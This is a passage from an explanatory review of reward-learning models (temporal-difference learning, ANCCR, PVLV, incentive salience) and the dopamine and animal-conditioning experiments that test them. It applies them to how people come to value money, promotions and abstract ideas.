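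### How value spreads to things that never led to reward

So far, each state has had its own entry in a list, and learning about one state has had no effect on the others. Nobody could learn about the world that way, since almost every situation is slightly new. Many TD models instead describe a state by its features and store a weight for each feature:

$$V(s) = w_1 x_1(s) + w_2 x_2(s) + \dots$$

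Here *x₁* is 1 if the first feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and *w₁* is the value that the learner has attached to it. The error now corrects the weight of every feature that is present:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,x_i$$

Schultz and colleagues simulated a creature that could see only how much of its visual field was blue, green or red, and let it learn how much reward blocks of each colour contained. With only three stored weights, one for each colour, it could assign a value to any place it looked at in an arena. When it turned its gaze towards a place with more blue, the most rewarding colour, the prediction error was positive, and the creature could use this to decide where to go.

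An unfamiliar currency can inherit value in the same way. Suppose a home banknote has three features: printed paper, a number, and a familiar portrait. If the features' weights start at zero and the note reliably leads to a meal worth 10, each weight ends up at about 3.3. A foreign note that shares the paper and the number is then worth about 6.7 before anyone has bought anything with it.

If a local shop refuses the foreign note, the error is −6.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights of the two features the notes share fall by about 0.67 each. The predicted value of the foreign note drops to 5.3, and that of the home note drops to 8.7, though the home note is still worth as much as before. Experience with both notes eventually moves all the value onto the portrait, the only feature that differs between them.

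Value doesn't attach to everything that accompanies a reward, because the weights of all the cues present add up to a single prediction. In a phenomenon called blocking, rats that have learned that a light predicts food learn nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already predicts all of the food, so there is no prediction error left to give the sound value.

Features partly answer the question Hull left open about promotions. If the cortex represents every form the news can take as "promotion", a single weight on that concept gives them all value. The rule takes the features as given, though, so it can explain how "promotion" becomes valuable once a brain has the concept, but not how the brain acquires the concept.

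There is some evidence that people generalise value like this. In *How glitter relates to gold*, Kahnt, Park and colleagues found that people's responses to a stimulus depended on how similar it was to those they had learned about, and linked this to prediction errors in the striatum. People can also learn fine distinctions. In *Dopamine regulates stimulus generalization in the human hippocampus*, participants learned within 50 trials the difference between a striped pattern that paid 20 cents half the time and one tilted 12 degrees further that never paid.

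People might also treat similar things alike because they mistake one for the other. *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* addresses this by comparing models of how people learn to avoid bad outcomes. In the best model, value itself spread between similar stimuli. However, the stimuli were angled stripes, which are very different from currencies, so such experiments provide little evidence about how far value spreads between abstract ideas.

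### The dopamine recordings

The TD error began as a quantity in an algorithm. It was linked to the brain through recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory made the recordings, and Montague and colleagues used them to build their model.

In one experiment, monkeys reached into a covered box that sometimes contained a piece of apple. Over 80 percent of the recorded neurons fired briefly when the monkey touched the food, but not when it moved its arm or touched a bare wire. The monkeys had also learned to reach when they saw or heard the door of the box open. On those trials, 77 percent of the neurons fired when the door opened and did not respond to the food. They did not respond this way when the door opened outside the task.

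In other experiments, a light signaled a monkey to press a lever for fruit juice. At first, the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If another light always came on one second before the signal to press, the neurons fired at the earlier light instead. If the delay varied, they responded to both lights. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual level at about the time the juice would have come.

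The TD error behaves this way. In the promotion example, the first meal gives an error of 10. Once the values have settled, the meal and the banknote give no error, and only the news still gives one, of 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. A missing meal then gives an error of −10. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so the model represents the error as a rise or fall from a resting rate.

When Montague and colleagues simulated the light-and-juice task, the error moved from the juice to the light over about 60 trials. During those trials, it was spread thinly over the interval between light and juice, so they did not expect to see a clear burst travelling backwards. After they stopped the simulated juice at trial 70, the response to the light disappeared by about trial 120. The model also reproduced the effect of the varying delay.

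The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto had developed the algorithm without knowing about these recordings. But the model had to assume that the brain represents a light as a series of separate signals, one for each moment after the light comes on, and Schultz and colleagues admit that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this.

The model predicted that if juice came early, the neurons would fire at the new time and their firing would then dip at the old one. In the experiment, juice that came half a second early did produce a burst, but no dip followed. This is stronger evidence against the model's assumption about timing than against the idea of a prediction error. Montague and colleagues had noted that the predicted dip depended on details of how the brain represents time.

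Dopamine neurons also respond to unrewarded stimuli that look like rewarded ones, which fits the idea that value spreads through shared features. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) described dopamine neurons as sending a global signal to the striatum and frontal cortex, though later experiments have challenged that reading.

Dopamine neurons fired in much the same way for apple and for juice, so their signal doesn't indicate which reward was better than expected. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal relying on this global signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They suggest that other brain structures identify the reward while dopamine neurons supply the teaching signal.

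## Whether dopamine carries the teaching signal these models need

The TD account of how a banknote becomes valuable needs something in the brain to carry the prediction error, and dopamine is the leading candidate. The monkey recordings show that dopamine firing resembles this error, but other learning rules can produce much the same pattern. Neuroscientists have recently designed experiments for which the rules predict different results.

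### Looking back from the reward

In TD learning, an animal predicts forward from each cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals look back from each reward instead. An animal meets far more sights and sounds than rewards, so it is easier to search memory when a reward arrives than to make predictions from everything. They call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It has five steps:

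1. The animal keeps a fading memory trace of recent events.
2. When a reward arrives, the animal compares the strength of a cue's trace at that moment with its average strength. A stronger trace than average means that the cue comes before rewards more often than chance would explain.
3. Bayes' rule, a theorem about conditional probabilities, turns this backward link into a forward prediction of how often the reward follows the cue.
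4. A weighted sum of the backward and forward links gives the "net contingency" between cue and reward.
5. The animal adjusts this figure for other cues that could explain the reward. Dopamine signals the result, which indicates whether an event is worth finding the causes of.

Once a cue is linked strongly enough to reward, the animal starts to learn what comes before that cue too. ANCCR can therefore also build a chain from a meal back to a banknote and then to a payday.

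The third step uses this formula:

$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue}) = P(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose a person's phone rings 100 times in a month and brings good news 10 times, and good news never comes any other way. A ring came before every piece of good news, so the backward probability is 100 percent. Multiplying that by the ratio of good news to rings, 10/100, gives a forward probability of 10 percent. If the good news stops, the forward probability falls to zero and the person no longer hurries to the phone. The backward probability stays at 100 percent, because the person updates it only when good news arrives.

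Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests on mice while measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest. In one test, eight mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under TD learning, the dopamine response should be largest at first, when the sugar is most surprising, and then shrink slightly. Instead it grew in every mouse, although the mice drank eagerly from the first drop.

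In another test, mice heard one tone, then a second, and then got sugar. The researchers silenced the dopamine neurons from the second tone until the reward. Their TD simulation predicted that the mice would not learn to lick in anticipation, but all of them did.

Jeong and colleagues also saw no burst of dopamine moving gradually back from the reward to the cue, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with another recent study. TD learning is also hard to test more generally, because its predictions depend on how the animal divides time into states. They tested the conventional ways of dividing time and concede that they could not rule out every alternative. They see this flexibility as a fault in TD learning, because it makes the theory very hard to refute.

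### Giving the reward away for free

In a contingency-degradation experiment, the researcher weakens the link between a cue and a reward by also giving the reward at other times. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained 30 thirsty mice with two odours. Water followed odour A 75 percent of the time and never followed odour B. On 40 percent of trials, nothing happened. One group then received free water on three quarters of these empty trials. Another group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

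A common measure of contingency, the probability of reward with the cue minus the probability without it, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. But only the mice that received unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to the odour also fell more than the other group's.

TD learning can explain the difference if the wait between trials has value. Suppose odour A leads to a state worth 8, γ is 0.9 and the wait is worth 1. When the odour arrives, the error is 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2. If free water raises the value of the wait to 4, the error drops to 3.2. When odour C signals the extra water, the water is always at least a few seconds away during the wait, so the wait gains less value.

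Qian and colleagues' best model assumes that the mouse can't tell exactly when the next trial will start, but becomes more confident that the trial is close as time passes. They also trained a small neural network using only TD errors and the sequence of odours and water, and it developed similar states without anyone specifying them. ANCCR did not reproduce the results with any of 21,000 combinations of settings. It first compares a cue's trace with its average, and this comparison gives nearly the same value for both groups.

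A commentary in the same journal issue, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the result reaffirms the prediction-error account. An earlier experiment, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, had favoured a causal model. Two cues each came before a different food, and the researchers also gave one of the foods without its cue. Only the cue for that food then drew a weaker response. Qian and colleagues showed that their TD models could also reproduce this finding.

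The mice may have licked less without valuing odour A less. In the TD model, the value of the state after odour A is unchanged, because water still follows 75 percent of the time. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* revisits contingency degradation and finds that licking follows the average dopamine response instead of value. If so, a cue can lose its immediate effect on behaviour while the animal's estimate of what follows stays the same.

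### Erasing a learned link

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have treated odours A and C as similar because both led to the same water. If a mouse has learned that an odour comes before water, extra water after odour C fits that pattern, but free water does not. ANCCR reproduces Qian and colleagues' result once it includes this kind of generalisation. As evidence for generalisation, Jeong and colleagues cite how quickly the mice learned about odour C. Qian and colleagues' neural network also came to represent the two odours almost identically. Generalisation is therefore plausible, but Jeong and colleagues added it to ANCCR to accommodate a result that the original model had got wrong.

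Their new experiments are better evidence for ANCCR because they tested an unusual prediction for a theory of learning. If animals update the backward link only at rewards, presenting a cue without its reward should suppress behaviour but leave the memory intact, while presenting the reward without the cue should erase the memory.

Mice learned that each of two tones led to sugar half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar until they stopped responding to it. A second group had the same experience of tone A, but mixed with trials in which tone B still led to sugar. Both groups then heard both tones without sugar and were retrained. The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 percent of them never relearned it.

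In another group, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. These mice relearned tone A quickly, which suggests that erasing the link between a reward and an absent cue requires the dopamine response to that reward.

Some prediction-error models explain quick relearning by assuming that the animal keeps the old memory and assigns the extinction trials to a new, hidden context. To test this explanation, the researchers gave mice five days of tone A without sugar, followed by days of tone B with sugar. If the explanation were right, the memory of tone A should have survived and the mice should have relearned it quickly. But they relearned it slowly, as ANCCR predicted. The type of neural network that Qian and colleagues had used also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

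Neither account explains all the results in its original form. TD learning needs a suitable representation of waiting time, and ANCCR needs generalisation between cues. The erasure results are harder for existing prediction-error models to explain than the degradation results are for ANCCR, though a prediction-error model that stores memories differently might still explain the erasure results.

### Why spaced rewards teach more

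In most learning models, an animal learns from each pairing of cue and reward, so more pairings mean more learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mice trained for about an hour a day with a short tone followed by sugar water. Mice with a minute between trials had 50 pairings a day, and mice with ten minutes between trials had 6.

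| Time between trials | Average pairings needed to learn |
| --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 1 minute | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 |

As the interval between pairings rose from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the number of pairings the mice needed fell in proportion, so total training time stayed at roughly an hour and a half. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 pairings at one-minute intervals and 3.6 at ten-minute intervals. The rule failed at one-hour intervals, where it predicted 1.3 pairings but the mice needed 3.6.

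Several controls suggest that the time between rewards caused the difference in learning speed. Mice given only six pairings a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly as the other one-minute mice. Extra tones without sugar during the ten-minute gaps did not slow learning. Mice on the one-minute schedule needed only 45 rewards to learn, instead of 94, when half of the rewards were left out. Free chocolate milk during the gaps raised the number of pairings needed only from 8.8 to 12, whereas a rule that counted all rewards alike predicted about 27. Learning speed therefore seems to depend mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

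ANCCR predicts this proportionality. In the model, the animal updates the backward link only at rewards, but it updates the overall frequencies of cue and reward continuously. Bayes' rule gives a sensible answer only if both estimates cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each reward must change the backward link ten times as much.

Burke and colleagues could make TD learning fit the behaviour approximately by scaling its learning rate with the interval, but nothing in TD learning calls for this adjustment. They also consider information-based theories, in which learning depends on how much a cue raises the expected rate of reward. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* takes this approach. According to Burke and colleagues, such theories predict that leaving out half the rewards will not change the number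 of rewards needed, though a version in which learning happens at rewards might predict a change.

### Other jobs for dopamine

Dopamine sometimes rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward. This is puzzling if dopamine signals an error in predicting reward, because a predictable reward should produce no error on the way. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar a second later. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed pitch steadily, so that the pitch indicated how close the sugar was. The average gap between trials was either 8 or 55 seconds. Dopamine ramped up only when the pitch changed and the gap was short. Ramping also depended on the gap when mice ran down a virtual corridor.

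ANCCR had predicted this pattern. In ANCCR, the animal keeps shorter memory traces when events come quickly, so the later parts of the tone are more closely linked with the reward than the earlier parts. But prediction error can also explain ramps, for example if the changing tone keeps correcting an uncertain estimate of the time left. The finding constrains the possible theories but does little to settle which is right.

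*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) more directly challenges the idea that dopamine adds value to cues. In three experiments, the researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned to associate the cues with the later events, but the cues themselves did not become valuable. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* proposes that dopamine determines how much an animal learns from an error instead of signalling the error itself.

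### PVLV: separate predictors for innate and learned reward

In *PVLV* (2007), O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues kept prediction errors but dropped the chain of estimates used in TD learning. Their model has two systems. The primary-value system learns when to expect innate reward and cancels the dopamine burst when the reward comes as expected. The learned-value system learns which cues accompany reward and produces a burst when such a cue appears.

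Both systems use a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. That rule alone would soon teach the learned-value system that a cue is worthless, because there is no food at the moment when the cue appears. PVLV avoids this by restricting when the system learns:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(r - LV)\,x & \text{if innate reward is present or expected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *LV* is the learned value, *r* is the innate reward, *x* is 1 if the cue is present or the animal is holding it in mind, and *w* is the cue's weight. Suppose α is 0.5 and someone holds a banknote during a meal with an innate reward of 10. The note's value rises to 5, and to 7.5 after a second meal. Looking at the note at home, when no meal is expected, doesn't change its value. If the person expects a meal and doesn't get one, the value falls from 7.5 to 3.75.

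*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) presents the primary value, learned value (PVLV) model, which places the learned-value system in the amygdala and the primary-value system in the ventral striatum. In experiments cited in the paper, when reward came more than about four seconds after a cue, dopamine neurons learned to respond to the cue but hardly reduced their response to the reward. Simple temporal-difference (TD) models predict that the response will move from the reward to the cue. PVLV also explains why no dip in dopamine firing followed when juice came early in Schultz's experiments, because in the model the frontal cortex holds an expectation of the reward and clears it once the reward arrives.

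The restriction on learning makes it hard for a cue to gain value from another cue, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. O'Reilly and colleagues assign this to a different part of the amygdala, citing evidence that first-order and second-order conditioning depend on different areas. They predict that a third link in the chain will be weak or absent, and the only two published reports they found were consistent with this. TD learning has no such limit. Mollick and colleagues found that their simulations also needed separate pathways for evidence that a reward is coming and evidence that it is not.

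### What the accounts imply for pay and promotion

None of these experiments involved wages or job titles, and Burke and colleagues' longest interval between trials was an hour. Applying the models to a monthly salary or a promotion is therefore an inference.

With a fixed learning rate, plain TD learning would be slow. At a rate of 0.1, a person who had been promoted five times would have learned only 41 percent of a promotion's eventual value, and less for the steps leading up to it. Timing is also a problem, because in the synapses studied so far, dopamine strengthens a connection only if it arrives about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a hypothesis about teaching methods for autistic learners, argues that the important delay is the one before the first reliable sign of reward. A manager's praise could then reinforce work weeks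 before the salary is paid, provided that praise already has value.

ANCCR implies that rare rewards teach more per occasion, so a few paydays might be enough. It is impossible to say how few, since the proportional rule already fails when rewards are an hour apart. The chocolate-milk result suggests that daily meals would not slow learning about pay much, if the brain treats meals and pay as different kinds of reward. But looking back from a meal would teach a person almost nothing about promotions, because hardly any meals come soon after a promotion. A promotion would have to become linked to a rarer reward that it usually precedes, such as a round of congratulations.

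In PVLV, a promotion is too many steps from a meal to gain much value through the chain. To gain more, it would have to lead directly to an innate reward, or the person would have to be thinking of it when one arrived. The same restriction on learning could explain why a miser keeps valuing his coins, which plain TD learning could not. If he counts them without expecting a meal, he never triggers the update that would lower their value.

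## When a cue comes to be wanted for itself

A miser who hoards coins seems to want them for their own sake, but he may only be looking forward to what they could buy. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these two motives in animals, using lights and tones instead of coins.

### Working for a light

In the standard experiment, as Rigoli describes it, rats repeatedly see a light and then get food, until the light alone makes them salivate. Researchers then add a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food. The rats press it again and again, and because the lever has never earned them food, the pressing can't be a leftover habit.

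Animals can do a lot of work for a cue. Leonard, Elam and colleagues (2025), in *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, trained mice to press a lever for sugar water, which came with a tone and a light after 11 presses on average. They then gave sugar only every fourth time, and the other times the presses earned just one second of tone and light. The mice pressed more than before, although they earned less sugar. They may have been working for the cue, but mice that only wanted sugar would also have had to press more, because each serving now took about 44 presses.

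Nicotine's effect is better evidence. Nicotine did not increase pressing when every completed round brought sugar, but when most rounds brought only the cue, a tone and light, it increased pressing in the mice that normally pressed least. This effect disappeared when the tone and light came at times unrelated to the pressing.

The rats in the standard experiment may press because the light has acquired a value of its own. Or the light itself may be worth nothing to them, and they may press because they have learned that it leads to food. If food is worth 10 and the rat expects it after the light with probability 0.9, pressing is worth 9 on either view, whether the rat looks up a stored value of 9 or calculates 0.9 × 10.

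The two views lead to different predictions about a rat whose food has become repulsive. If the rat wants the light for itself, it should keep working for the light. If the want no longer depends on food at all, it should also last after the food stops coming, and the rat might even prefer the light to the food. These are separate tests, and a cue can pass one but fail another.

### When the reward becomes repulsive

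In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) ran the devaluation test. Their rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick, so the sugar lost its appeal. After that, the rats could press a lever that produced the cue. If they had pressed only because they expected sugar, they should have stopped, but they kept pressing. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

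Temporal-difference (TD) learning explains this result easily. The rats had never seen the cue lead to sugar they disliked, so nothing had lowered the cue's stored value. Their want for the cue was independent of the sugar in the sense that this value was out of date. Other research has found that actions resist devaluation after long training but not short training. Rigoli suggests that the same may be true of cues, but no one has tested this.

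In 2007, Kathryn Burke, Franz and colleagues repeated the test with eleven rats in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. (This is not the Burke whose mice learned faster from widely spaced rewards.) The researchers presented a cue before flavoured sugar pellets, then used lithium chloride to put some of the rats off the pellets. They removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain, one of which produced the cue and the other a control cue. The rats worked more for the cue that had come with pellets, with no detectable difference between those that had been put off the pellets and those that had not. With so few rats, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the healthy comparison rats in a second experiment behaved the same way.

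Burke and colleagues also made a cue that should have had no value of its own. They used two pellet flavours that rats like equally, such as banana and grape, and trained the rats in two stages:

| Stage | Cues | Pellets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Light A | Banana |
| 1 | Light B | Grape |
| 2 | Light A with sound X | Banana |
| 2 | Light B with sound Y | Banana |

In the second stage, light A already predicts banana pellets, so the rats have nothing to learn about sound X, which is called the blocking effect. Light B predicts grape pellets, so the banana flavour is a surprise, but the pellets are just as good as expected. If each flavour is worth 10, the prediction error is 10 − 10 = 0 and sound Y gains no value, though a rat can still learn that Y goes with banana.

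The five rats in this experiment worked for Y about as much as for light A, and much more than for X. Plain TD learning can't explain this, because it gives both X and Y a value of zero, but the signpost view can, because Y signaled which food to expect. In a companion study, Burke and colleagues found that devaluing the food stopped rats from working for such a cue. That result also counters a possible objection to the devaluation experiments, that rats made sick in their home cages might still have expected good pellets in the test chamber.

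Animals therefore seem to work for a cue either because it has value or because it brings a particular reward to mind. An ordinary cue probably does both. Brain damage affects these two motives differently. In the companion study, rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the cortex just above the eyes, still worked for an ordinary cue but not for one like Y. Rats with damage to the amygdala learned normally that a cue came before food, but would not work for the cue even when the food was still good. Some of this damage extended into a neighbouring part of the amygdala, so it is unclear which part mattered.

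### When a cue has never been paired with food

In second-order conditioning, animals learn to respond to a cue because it was paired with another cue they had already learned, as when Pavlov paired a black square with a metronome. *SSCC TD*, a paper about a version of TD learning, simulated an experiment by Holland and Rescorla in which animals experienced a light with food 84 times, then a click with the light 16 times without food. Animals trained this way come to respond to the click as well.

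Rigoli reports that after such training, Robert Rescorla devalued the food by letting the animals eat their fill or by making them sick. They stopped responding to the light, which had come with food, but still responded to the sound, which had come only with the light. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* reports the same pattern in Holland and Rescorla's work.

When food loses its value, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food can tell that the light no longer predicts something it wants. But if the animal learned to like a sound through its pairing with the light, and never linked the sound to food, the change in the food doesn't affect its response to the sound. The further a cue is from the original reward, the less it may depend on what that reward is now worth. If people are similar, a payslip could keep its appeal after the things money buys have lost theirs.

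Rescorla measured how the animals reacted to the cues, not whether they would work to get them, so the results may not show that the animals wanted the cues. The sound may have triggered the same excitement as the light without the animals wanting to hear it, much as a ringtone can make someone jump. Rigoli notes that no one has tested whether animals will work for a second-order cue after devaluation.

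The timing of the cues also matters. According to the review *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning*, animals seem to link the second cue directly to a response when the cues come one after the other, but to the first cue when the two come together. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* cites evidence, some of it from devaluation experiments, that animals can also link the second cue to the reward itself. In that case, they should want the cue less when they want the reward less.

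Second-order responses are also often faint. *Higher-Order Conditioning* quotes Pavlov's description of them as "in most cases very weak", with large differences between individual dogs. The same review describes a related procedure, sensory preconditioning, in which the tone and light are paired before the light has ever been paired with food. After the light is paired with food, animals respond to the tone too. The light had no value to pass on when the animals learned that the two went together, so they must have used their knowledge of what goes with what, which favours the signpost view.

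### When the reward stops coming

Conditioned reinforcers generally fail the extinction test. Animals gradually stop working for a cue once it has appeared often enough without the innate reward. TD learning predicts this as well, since the cue's stored value falls each time the reward fails to appear. The same mechanism lets a cue pass the devaluation test, because in Parkinson's experiment nothing had yet corrected the cue's value. The devaluation experiments therefore don't explain why a miser who counts his coins every day still wants them.

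Extinction may suppress a want without erasing it. An animal that has stopped reacting to a cue in one chamber often reacts again in another, and sometimes the reaction returns by itself after a delay. Similarly, Jeong and colleagues found that hearing a tone without sugar suppressed mice's behaviour but left the memory intact. Rigoli suggests that learned wants may return in the same way, but these recoveries were seen in studies of reactions such as salivation, and it is unclear whether the willingness to work for a cue also returns.

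Second-order cues may be more durable. In another experiment by Rescorla, rats learned that one cue came before an electric shock and that a second cue came before the first. The researchers then presented the first cue without shocks until the rats stopped fearing it (extinction), but the rats still feared the second. Human studies are less clear. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* describes two studies in which people's skin still responded to the second cue after extinction of the first, but neither included a comparison group without extinction, so the response may have weakened without being detected. One study with a proper comparison found that extinction had no effect on how strongly people judged the second cue to cause the outcome, but another found that it weakened the response.

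Cues that signal the absence of something bad could also be hard to extinguish. Rigoli cites experiments in which animals preferred options that produced a cue meaning no shock was coming, although the researchers did not establish that the animals wanted the cue for itself. Savings might work this way for someone who fears poverty, since every month without hardship would seem to confirm that the savings keep them safe.

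According to research on moral values, most people acquire their values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. Rigoli takes this as a hint that learned wants form early and then resist change. But people usually go on living among others who approve of those values, so the wants may last because something still rewards them, as with Allport's businessman.

### When the cue matters more than the reward

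*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing whether animals prefer a cue to the reward it signals. The experiment replaced food with direct stimulation of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a part of the midbrain. Mice whose dopamine neurons had been engineered to fire in response to laser light chose between turning a small wheel left or right. One direction produced a tone 70 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and the better direction changed without warning after 20 to 40 trials or more. After the tone, the mouse could lick a dry spout within a second to receive a second of stimulation.

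The mice learned to follow the better direction but did not always collect the stimulation. They tended to collect it less often in the sessions where they chose best. After a tone, they were about equally likely to repeat their choice whether or not they had licked to collect the stimulation. The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices. They set the value of a tone with stimulation at 1 and estimated the value of a tone without stimulation at almost exactly 1.

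The researchers then trained other mice on a version in which the tone and the stimulation began together, right after the choice, with no licking needed. Performance dropped sharply in sessions without the tone, even though the mice still received the stimulation. Timing can't explain this, because the tone came no sooner than the stimulation. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that the dopamine activity made the tone valuable, and that the tone then made the successful action valuable.

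Recordings from 5,109 neurons support this two-step account. In the middle part of the caudoputamen, the upper region of the striatum, 27 percent of neurons reflected the mice's estimates of how good each action was. In the nucleus accumbens, which receives most of the input from the stimulated dopamine neurons, only 14 percent did, but 56 percent responded to the tone.

This result in mice conflicts with the experiments of Sharpe and colleagues, in which rats learned which events went together during dopamine stimulation but the cues did not become valuable. The experiments used different species and tasks, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The mice were also never tested for long without stimulation, so the tone may have lost its value soon after stimulation ended.

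The result also may not apply to ordinary rewards. Laser stimulation has no taste, smell or appearance, so the tone may have been the only clear sign that a choice had been rewarded. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues point out that sugar comes with its own sensory cues. It also activates dopamine neurons in the neighbouring substantia nigra, and these neurons can probably reinforce actions directly.

### A pull that changes with the body

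A stored value changes only when new experience corrects it. In a different theory, called incentive salience, the brain generates a cue's pull afresh each time the animal meets the cue, by combining what the animal has learned with its present state, such as hunger or intoxication. The κ factor of Zhang and colleagues, which adjusts a cue's learned value to the body's current needs, belongs to this theory. Incentive salience is the quality that makes a cue attractive and draws an animal towards it. The theory separates this "wanting" from "liking", the pleasure of the reward when it arrives.

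Multiplying a value by κ can't make a disliked cue attractive, because κ is always positive. For those cases, Zhang and colleagues add its logarithm instead:

$$\text{pull} = V + \log \kappa$$

In one simulation, a cue for an unpleasantly salty taste acquires a value of about −1.3. If log κ rises to 2 when the animal runs short of salt, the cue's pull becomes +0.7, although its stored value is still −1.3. This change does not require the animal to taste salt in its new state.

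In the model, learning and motivation are separate, so an animal can want something more without expecting to enjoy it more. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain drug addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system respond too strongly, so that drug cues trigger stronger wanting for a long time. A person may then crave a drug that they know they will not enjoy. This is one way wanting can separate from reward, but it depends on the state of the brain when the cue appears, not on a learned value that has gone uncorrected.

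Incentive salience implies that a food cue stops attracting an animal as soon as the animal is full, whereas a stored value would have to be corrected first. Rescorla's animals did stop responding to the light once they were full, which fits both incentive salience and the signpost view. Incentive salience applies to cues that have been associated with the reward itself, so it doesn't explain why the animals kept responding to the sound.

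*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* tested a behaviour that resembles the magnet-like pull. When a cue for sugar appears, some rats go to the cue itself, while others go to the place where the sugar will arrive. After lithium chloride made the rats sick and sugar unappealing, they went less to the sugar's location but still approached the cue. A stored value would explain this better than a pull recalculated from the body's needs. But the sickness changed what the rats had learned about sugar, while κ represents how much the body needs it, so the result does not directly contradict incentive salience.

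### Does the brain distinguish means from ends?

Rigoli suggests that treating some means as ends saves effort. A chess player can't follow every line of play to checkmate, and early hunters faced problems that were probably just as complicated. If something leads to reward in most situations, it is simpler to pursue it directly than to work out each time what it will bring. Engineers use a similar method when they divide a long task into subgoals. But an animal that does this will sometimes pursue a subgoal that no longer leads to reward.

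Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithms have no basic distinction between means and ends. In his account, the steering subsystem judges whole thoughts, and the calculation is the same whether a thought is attractive for its own sake or for what it leads to. His example is his first smartphone. At first, the thought of taking it out of his pocket to check Twitter appealed to him only because of the checking. After enough repetitions, he started reaching for the phone without knowing why. Reaching for it had become attractive in itself, and nothing in his brain recorded that it had once been a means.

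This argument rests on everyday experience, and the rat experiments support only part of it. Burke and colleagues found that rats can work for a cue because of its general value or because of the specific food they associate with it, and that orbitofrontal damage disrupts only the second. So the brain seems to handle the two differently. But these are two ways of evaluating a cue, not labels attached to wants, and a single cue can involve both. Byrnes's claim could therefore still be true of the stored values themselves.

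As further support, Byrnes mentions a survey in which some people said they wanted beautiful things to exist even deep underground, where no one would ever see them. He expects that some people, if asked, would say they had never thought about it and would need a moment to decide. Someone asked whether they want a promotion for its own sake may likewise have no stored answer. They would have to imagine having the title without the pay or the congratulations, and notice whether it still appealed.

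## How abstract thoughts get credit when the reward comes late

An analyst in the shower thinks of a way to cut a monthly report from forty pages to five. Three weeks later, her manager praises the new version in front of the team. If she has a new thought every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day, about 120,000 thoughts come between the idea and the praise. She can learn from the praise to value such ideas only if her brain strengthens that one thought and leaves most of the others alone. It also has to strengthen the idea of shortening the report, not incidental details such as being in the shower.

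### Traces that fade

Eligibility traces, which many TD models add, could in principle let the praise reach back to the idea. Each feature *i* of a thought has its own trace, *eᵢ*, which fades from step to step:

$$e_i \leftarrow k\,e_i + x_i \qquad\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,e_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is 1 while the feature is in mind and 0 otherwise, and *k* is the fraction of the trace that survives each step. A prediction error δ changes each feature's weight *wᵢ* in proportion to its remaining trace.

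If *k* is 0.9, a trace that starts at 1 falls to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 10, praise would add 1 to the weight of the current thought, 0.35 to the weight of a thought ten steps back, 0.005 to one fifty steps back, and nothing to the analyst's idea.

A slower decay doesn't help much. For the idea's trace to still be 0.35 when the praise comes, *k* would have to be about 0.99999. Every thought in the three weeks between would then also have a trace of at least 0.35, and thoughts from the morning of the praise would get nearly three times as much credit as the idea.

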